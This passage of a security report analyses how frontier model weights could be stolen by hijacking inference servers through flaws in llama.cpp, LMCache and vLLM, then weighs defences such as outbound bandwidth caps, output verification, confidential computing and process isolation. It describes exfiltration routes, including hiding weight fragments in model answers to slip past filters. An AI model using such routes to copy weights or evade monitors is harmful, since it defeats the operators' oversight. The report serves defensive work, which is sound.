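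The llama.cpp documentation describes the RPC server as a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure", and warns against running it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. The server has no built-in authentication. These flaws are therefore weak evidence about whether a prompt could hijack a chatbot, but they are a serious problem for anyone who ignores the warning.

The weights are also easier to reach through a tensor service than through a server that returns only tokens. Each helper machine holds the part of the model it works on and normally returns arrays of numbers to the client, so an attacker who can read its memory might be able to copy weights without hijacking the machine. None of the advisories reports that anyone did this. Many people use llama.cpp with models that anyone can download, so their weights aren't worth stealing.

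The flaws in llama.cpp's RPC server affect only machines running that server. Faisal warns that companies often expose the server on broader internal networks than they realise, so an attacker who has broken into one machine may be able to reach it.

There doesn't seem to be a public count of exposed RPC servers. In a broader survey, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 294,000 public addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. An exposed tool isn't necessarily vulnerable, but the count suggests that a warning in the documentation won't keep every such service off the internet.

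llama.cpp's ordinary chat server, llama-server, has had memory flaws too. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* describes a use-after-free that could let an attacker run code without logging in. It works only if the operator has turned on a feature that puts an idle server to sleep, and the request has to arrive in the short period while the server is going to sleep. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describes a related race in six endpoints, including those that convert text to tokens and back. It scores 9.2, which is hard to square with how much has to go right for the attacker.

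Another flaw in llama-server, CVE-2026-137057, is in the code that handles output grammars. A request could make the server hang and use up its memory, but the only reported effect is an outage. llama.cpp's developers fixed it in build b12604 in November 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that researchers presented ten memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026.

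### LMCache and control without memory corruption

An attacker can also take over a serving process that has no memory error. One example is a 2026 flaw in LMCache, an open-source add-on that speeds up vLLM and similar servers by storing and sharing cached data.

LMCache can run as a separate cache server that vLLM's workers contact over the network. One type of message used pickle, a Python serialization format that can include instructions Python runs while unpacking the data. The server unpacked these messages before checking their type, so a single message from an unauthenticated sender could run commands on it. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that Yuval Moravchick of the security company JFrog found the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, and that JFrog disclosed it on October 7 with a severity score of 9.8.

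This attack is much simpler than the one on vLLM's video decoder. As with Triton's command injection, the attacker doesn't need any memory addresses, because pickle can run code by design. ASLR, stack canaries and non-executable memory therefore don't help. Neither does a memory-safe language, as the faulty code was in Python. vLLM's restricted loading mode for prompt embeddings is meant to prevent this kind of attack, but it let through a tensor that corrupted memory instead. Both kinds of flaw can be called "unsafe deserialization", so the label doesn't show whether an attack involves memory corruption.

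By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine. Other machines can reach it when an operator gives it a network address, as companies may do to share one cache among several machines. LMCache's Kubernetes example made the server listen on every network interface. The official container images ran it as root, which gave the attacker full rights inside the container. If LMCache runs inside a single vLLM process, it doesn't open the vulnerable port.

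The server handles cached data from users' requests, not the model's weights, so a thief would normally still have to gain access to a worker or the model files.

No fix existed when JFrog published its findings. By October 16, LMCache's developers had released version 0.5.6, which replaces pickle with a format that accepts only a fixed list of data types, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The new version also runs its containers without root privileges, and its example deployments no longer listen on the whole network. The flaw affects every version from 0.3.9, which came out in October 2025, to 0.5.5.

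Oligo Security had already found LMCache's flaw, an unsafe use of pickle, in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. The flaw spread as developers copied code from one project to another. The Hacker News (2025) traces the pattern, which Oligo named ShadowMQ, to Meta's Llama framework.

The pattern continued to appear after Oligo's warning. In 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported two more cases in SGLang and recommended that developers avoid pickle altogether. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes another in LMDeploy, a different model server. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after pickle had unpacked it.

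## From control of the server to a copy of the weights

The flaws in Triton and vLLM could give an attacker control of a process on a model server, but nobody who published them reported copying a model. The attacker would still have to read the weights and send them to another machine. Operators have safeguards against both steps, and some of these safeguards work even after an attacker has taken over the server.

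### What a hijacked process can read

A vLLM worker uses the weights for every token it generates, so an operator can't deny it access to them. An attacker who controls a worker can look for the weights in up to three places. GPU memory holds the copy in use, which the worker can use CUDA to copy to the host. The model files the worker loaded may still be on a disk it can read. If those files came from remote storage, the worker may also hold credentials for that storage.

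Encrypting the weight files protects them if someone steals a disk or a backup, but it doesn't help much against a hijacked worker, because the worker must decrypt the weights to run the model.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that PyTorch and vLLM keep weights in large contiguous regions of GPU memory, in a predictable order. Their software scatters the weights so that someone who captures raw memory from outside the server gets them in scrambled order. The server still reads the weights in their normal order, and so would an attacker inside the worker. Jain and colleagues don't claim that the software stops anyone who can modify the inference kernels.

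vLLM's API server never loads the weights, but it may be able to open the model files anyway. If all of vLLM's processes run under one user account in one container, the API server can usually read whatever the workers can. Where the operator keeps the files may therefore matter as much as which process the attacker hijacks.

Large models are harder to steal because they don't fit on a single GPU. An operator can split each layer across the GPUs or give each GPU several whole layers. Either way, the worker process for each GPU holds only part of the model, and that part can't answer prompts by itself. If a 1-terabyte model runs on 16 GPUs in two machines, each worker holds about 62 gigabytes and each machine holds half the model.

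Operators split models across machines for capacity and speed, but the split is a weak security barrier. The workers run the same code on the same requests, so an input that triggers a bug in one may trigger it in the others. Each machine may also keep a full set of the model files on its disk. Operators can easily fix this by giving each machine only the files it needs.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting data transfers between a system's components as well as transfers out of the system. This could stop a thief from quietly gathering the parts of a model on one machine. A tight limit wouldn't suit the links GPUs use to exchange intermediate results, because they normally carry a lot of data, but it could suit the connections to storage and other servers.

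### How long it takes to send a terabyte

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each. It takes up 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outbound connection gives the time needed to send it:

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
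| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the top speed, the thief could finish copying the weights before anyone read the first alert. At 10 megabits per second, the company's security staff would have more than a week to notice and cut the connection.

Such limits are practical because a language model's normal output is small. A server that generates 5,000 tokens per second across all users, at about four bytes of text per token, sends 20 kilobytes per second. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 19 months. Real traffic is heavier because servers add formatting to each piece of text they stream, and services that generate images or video send far more. Still, the operator of a text service can probably set a limit that slows a thief without customers noticing.

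An operator can also cap the total amount of data sent out, instead of the speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, which would be 1% of the example model, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in. The cap therefore also works against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

The same paper notes that text generally compresses much better than weights do, so operators who compress answers before sending them can set a lower cap without cutting off users. The paper also suggests stricter caps for stronger models. A weaker model would put questions to the strongest model, receive only very short answers limited to a set number of bits, and write the full reply to the user.

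Weights can also be compressed, so a thief may not need to send the full terabyte, and an operator should leave a margin for this when choosing a limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies ways to make weights harder to compress, and forensic watermarks that could help an owner identify a stolen copy.

Limiting each server's outbound traffic is not enough if an attacker controls many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model. With a limit of 10 megabits per second per server, they could send a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. The operator therefore also needs a limit for the whole data center. It should enforce both limits on separate network equipment, because an attacker with full control of a server could switch off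 a limit the server applies to itself.

### Checking the answers themselves

A model server has to send answers to users, even if every other route out of it is closed. An attacker who controls the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Simple filters can look for long strings of numbers or improbable text, but Rinberg and colleagues think a capable attacker could evade them.

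One proposed defense is to check that the answers really came from the model. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. A second, trusted server reruns the model with the same prompt and seed and estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token. The checker has to allow for small differences between the two runs because GPUs can round numbers differently each time. Any data hidden in the answers must fit within that allowance or risk detection.

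On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. Rinberg and colleagues apply this figure to a 1-terabyte model whose servers send 1,000 gigabytes a day. The method would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might have lost much of its value.

Their design suits the threat from memory corruption well because it assumes the attacker already controls the inference server. However, the checking server must remain outside the attacker's control, and it needs its own copy of the weights. It can run simpler software on isolated hardware because it doesn't have to serve users quickly. It can also process a finished answer all at once, which is faster than generating it token by token. The largest model they tested is far smaller than the one in their example.

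### What Anthropic has published about its limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard called ASL-3. The limits, which Anthropic called preliminary, were among more than 100 controls meant to protect the weights. Its systems can block traffic if they detect unusual bandwidth use that suggests theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems.

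The announcement doesn't give a speed, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take or judge how strong the control is. Keeping the number secret is reasonable, since publishing it would help a thief plan.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. Several protect against stolen employee accounts and infected laptops. For instance, employees' devices run only approved software, and a second employee has to approve access to the weights. These controls wouldn't stop a crafted request that hijacks an inference worker, because the worker already has the weights.

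Other controls on the list apply more directly. Besides the bandwidth limits, Anthropic separates networks of different sensitivity, monitors activity for anomalies, and prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Its systems also reject operations that use stolen credentials from an unapproved network location, which would make a storage key taken from a hijacked worker less useful elsewhere.

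Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so it is unclear whether the outbound limits are among them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of that month, also reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, its internal services must verify each other's identity, and fewer accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights. The default block complements a bandwidth limit. A hijacked worker on such a cluster shouldn't be able to open its own connection to the attacker's machine, so the attacker would have to use a route that the company allows and can monitor.

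By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. It had also started signing all of its internal token traffic to detect changes made in transit, and had found one harmless glitch this way. One of Rinberg's co-authors works at Anthropic, but the company doesn't say that the prototype uses their method. It says the aim is to protect the integrity of the output.

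Anthropic also said it would soon deploy inference systems in isolated environments. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, so it seems to have changed its mind, at least about inference.

This report has less detail about other laboratories. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that each policy it studied committed the developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. These commitments don't show which controls a company uses or how strict they are.

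### Confidential computing

When a company rents GPUs from a cloud provider, the provider's staff or its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) could normally read whatever is in memory. Confidential computing uses the processor's hardware to prevent this.

On an H100, the customer's program runs inside a confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, even someone with access to the hypervisor or the whole system can't read that machine's memory. The CPU also stops the GPU from reading that memory directly, so NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, has to manage data transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU. Jain and colleagues explain that these transfers are encrypted and that the GPU controls which code can read its memory.

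The customer can check that the protection is on before handing over a model. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces a signed report of what is running, and a key service releases the key to the encrypted weights only if the report is acceptable. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers includes this step.

Attestation can confirm that an approved version of the server started, but that version may still contain a buffer overflow. Once an attacker hijacks the worker, the hardware runs the attacker's instructions as part of the customer's program, with the same access to the weights.

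Although confidential computing turns off HMM, it wouldn't have stopped the attack on vLLM's video decoder, because that attack begins in a host process inside the protected machine. Confidential computing can also make an attack harder to observe from outside, because the cloud provider can't inspect the program's memory, so the customer has to do its own monitoring.

Confidential computing may not cover all the hardware that runs a large model. Jain and colleagues note that when many machines share the work, a single unprotected machine breaks the protection. NVIDIA's operations guide describes one mode in which each confidential virtual machine can use only one GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection across 72 GPUs.

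NVIDIA says protected programs can run at up to 98% of normal performance, while Jain and colleagues cite added delays of roughly 10% to 20%. The figures may measure different things, since a service can handle almost as many requests in total even if each takes longer. Jain and colleagues say most inference still runs without this protection.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before testing it, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

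Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that its candidate projects in February 2026 included a study of whether confidential computing could cover all its model research and development. By April, the two projects it had under way were a simulated high-security environment and the check on model outputs.

### Separating the parts of a server

A media decoder takes a file's bytes and returns an array of numbers. It doesn't need the weights or a network connection, so an operator can run it in a separate process that has neither. If vLLM had decoded videos this way, an attacker who exploited the FFmpeg flaw could have returned false pixels and perhaps seen other users' files, but would have needed another flaw to reach the weights. Starting a fresh process for each file would protect the other users' files too.

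The same separation helps when the GPU does the decoding. Each GPU program has its own page table, so a faulty kernel in a separate decoding process shouldn't normally be able to reach a worker's weights.

The server must still check what the decoder sends back, for example that the array's length matches its stated width and height. Triton's Python backend and LMCache both had security flaws because they trusted data from another process. Messages to a process that holds weights should have a simple, fixed format, and the process should treat every value in them as untrusted.

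Some user input must always reach the worker, which needs the tokens and the block tables, so an attacker who exploited a bug in an attention kernel could still reach the weights. Separating the decoder from the worker probably improves security the most for the effort, because it moves a large amount of old C and C++ code away from the weights, but defences for GPU memory itself would still be useful.

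Least privilege means giving each process only the access it needs. The API server doesn't need access to the model folder, and a worker doesn't need a route to the internet. A worker can also drop its access to the model files after loading the weights, though it will need that access again if it restarts. No process should run as root, because root access is much more useful to a thief than an account that can run one model. Even the most restricted worker, however, can read its own share of the weights.

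Containers restrict which files and processes a program can see. Ordinary containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let an attacker escape the container. NVIDIA's design uses Kata containers, which put each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. This makes it harder for an attacker to move from the model server to other software on the same machine. It does little to protect the weights, because a worker normally keeps them inside the container that the attacker has hijacked.

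Patching removes the flaw only after someone has found and fixed it. Until then, an operator can turn off the affected feature or block access to it. Operators also need to know which libraries their packages contain, since a package may include an outdated copy of a library, as OpenCV did with FFmpeg.

### Which attackers the defences are meant to stop

Server hijacking is only one way to steal a model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) surveyed the possible attacks in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists running unauthorized code as the first of nine categories. This category includes attacks on flaws that already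 have a patch and on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the defenders. Hijacking a model server through memory corruption belongs in this category. The next category is the misuse of stolen credentials, which would let a thief take the weights without exploiting a bug in the server.

The RAND report also defines five security levels. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the first as enough to stop amateurs and the third as enough to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The fourth is meant to stop the more routine operations of the world's most capable cyber powers, and the fifth might stop most of their top-priority operations. Rinberg and colleagues designed their output check to help move a company from the third level to the fourth.

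Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers most attackers who don't work for a state. It excludes states that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days, and sophisticated insiders. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, called an earlier version of the insider exception dubious because outsiders can often hack an insider. The same reasoning applies to a worker process, which has constant access to the weights and takes input from outsiders.

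Two contestants took over Triton at Pwn2Own, so a new attack on a model server isn't necessarily the work of a state. But the contest didn't require them to find a large model, copy it past a limit on outbound traffic or avoid detection. A well-defended laboratory would be a much harder target than the contest server.

The August 2026 risk report is no more reassuring about the strongest attackers than RAND's earlier work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains. It expected the problem to get harder as companies add computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and thought that blocking other ways to extract a model's abilities would make stealing the weights more attractive.

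RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, while a company can keep its weights in a few places and monitor the data that leaves them.

### Public evidence on frontier servers and on theft

Published security documents contain more detail about the controls around frontier models than about the servers that run them. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, the company served its main models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights may be in several companies' data centers. The report's list of controls doesn't name the inference software or the libraries that decode users' images, so readers can't tell from it whether any of the flaws in Triton, vLLM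 or FFmpeg ever applied to Claude.

A laboratory that writes its own server would avoid bugs in vLLM's code but could still inherit bugs from the same decoders and NVIDIA libraries. Its own code would also have bugs, and outside researchers would have a harder time finding them. Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder too, because many of the GPU attacks that researchers have demonstrated required knowledge of exact software versions and memory layouts.

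There doesn't seem to be a publicly known case of anyone stealing a model's weights through memory corruption in a model server. Publicized incidents involved other routes. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an API key that gave them access to unreleased models for about two weeks. They could send prompts to the models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* confirms that nobody took any weights.

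In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It can reproduce some of the original's abilities without access to the weights or a flaw in the server. For many would-be thieves, it is probably cheaper than exploiting a chain of memory bugs.

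A successful theft might not become public, because the victim might never notice it or might choose not to disclose it. Anthropic's (2026) policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, classes both the unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.
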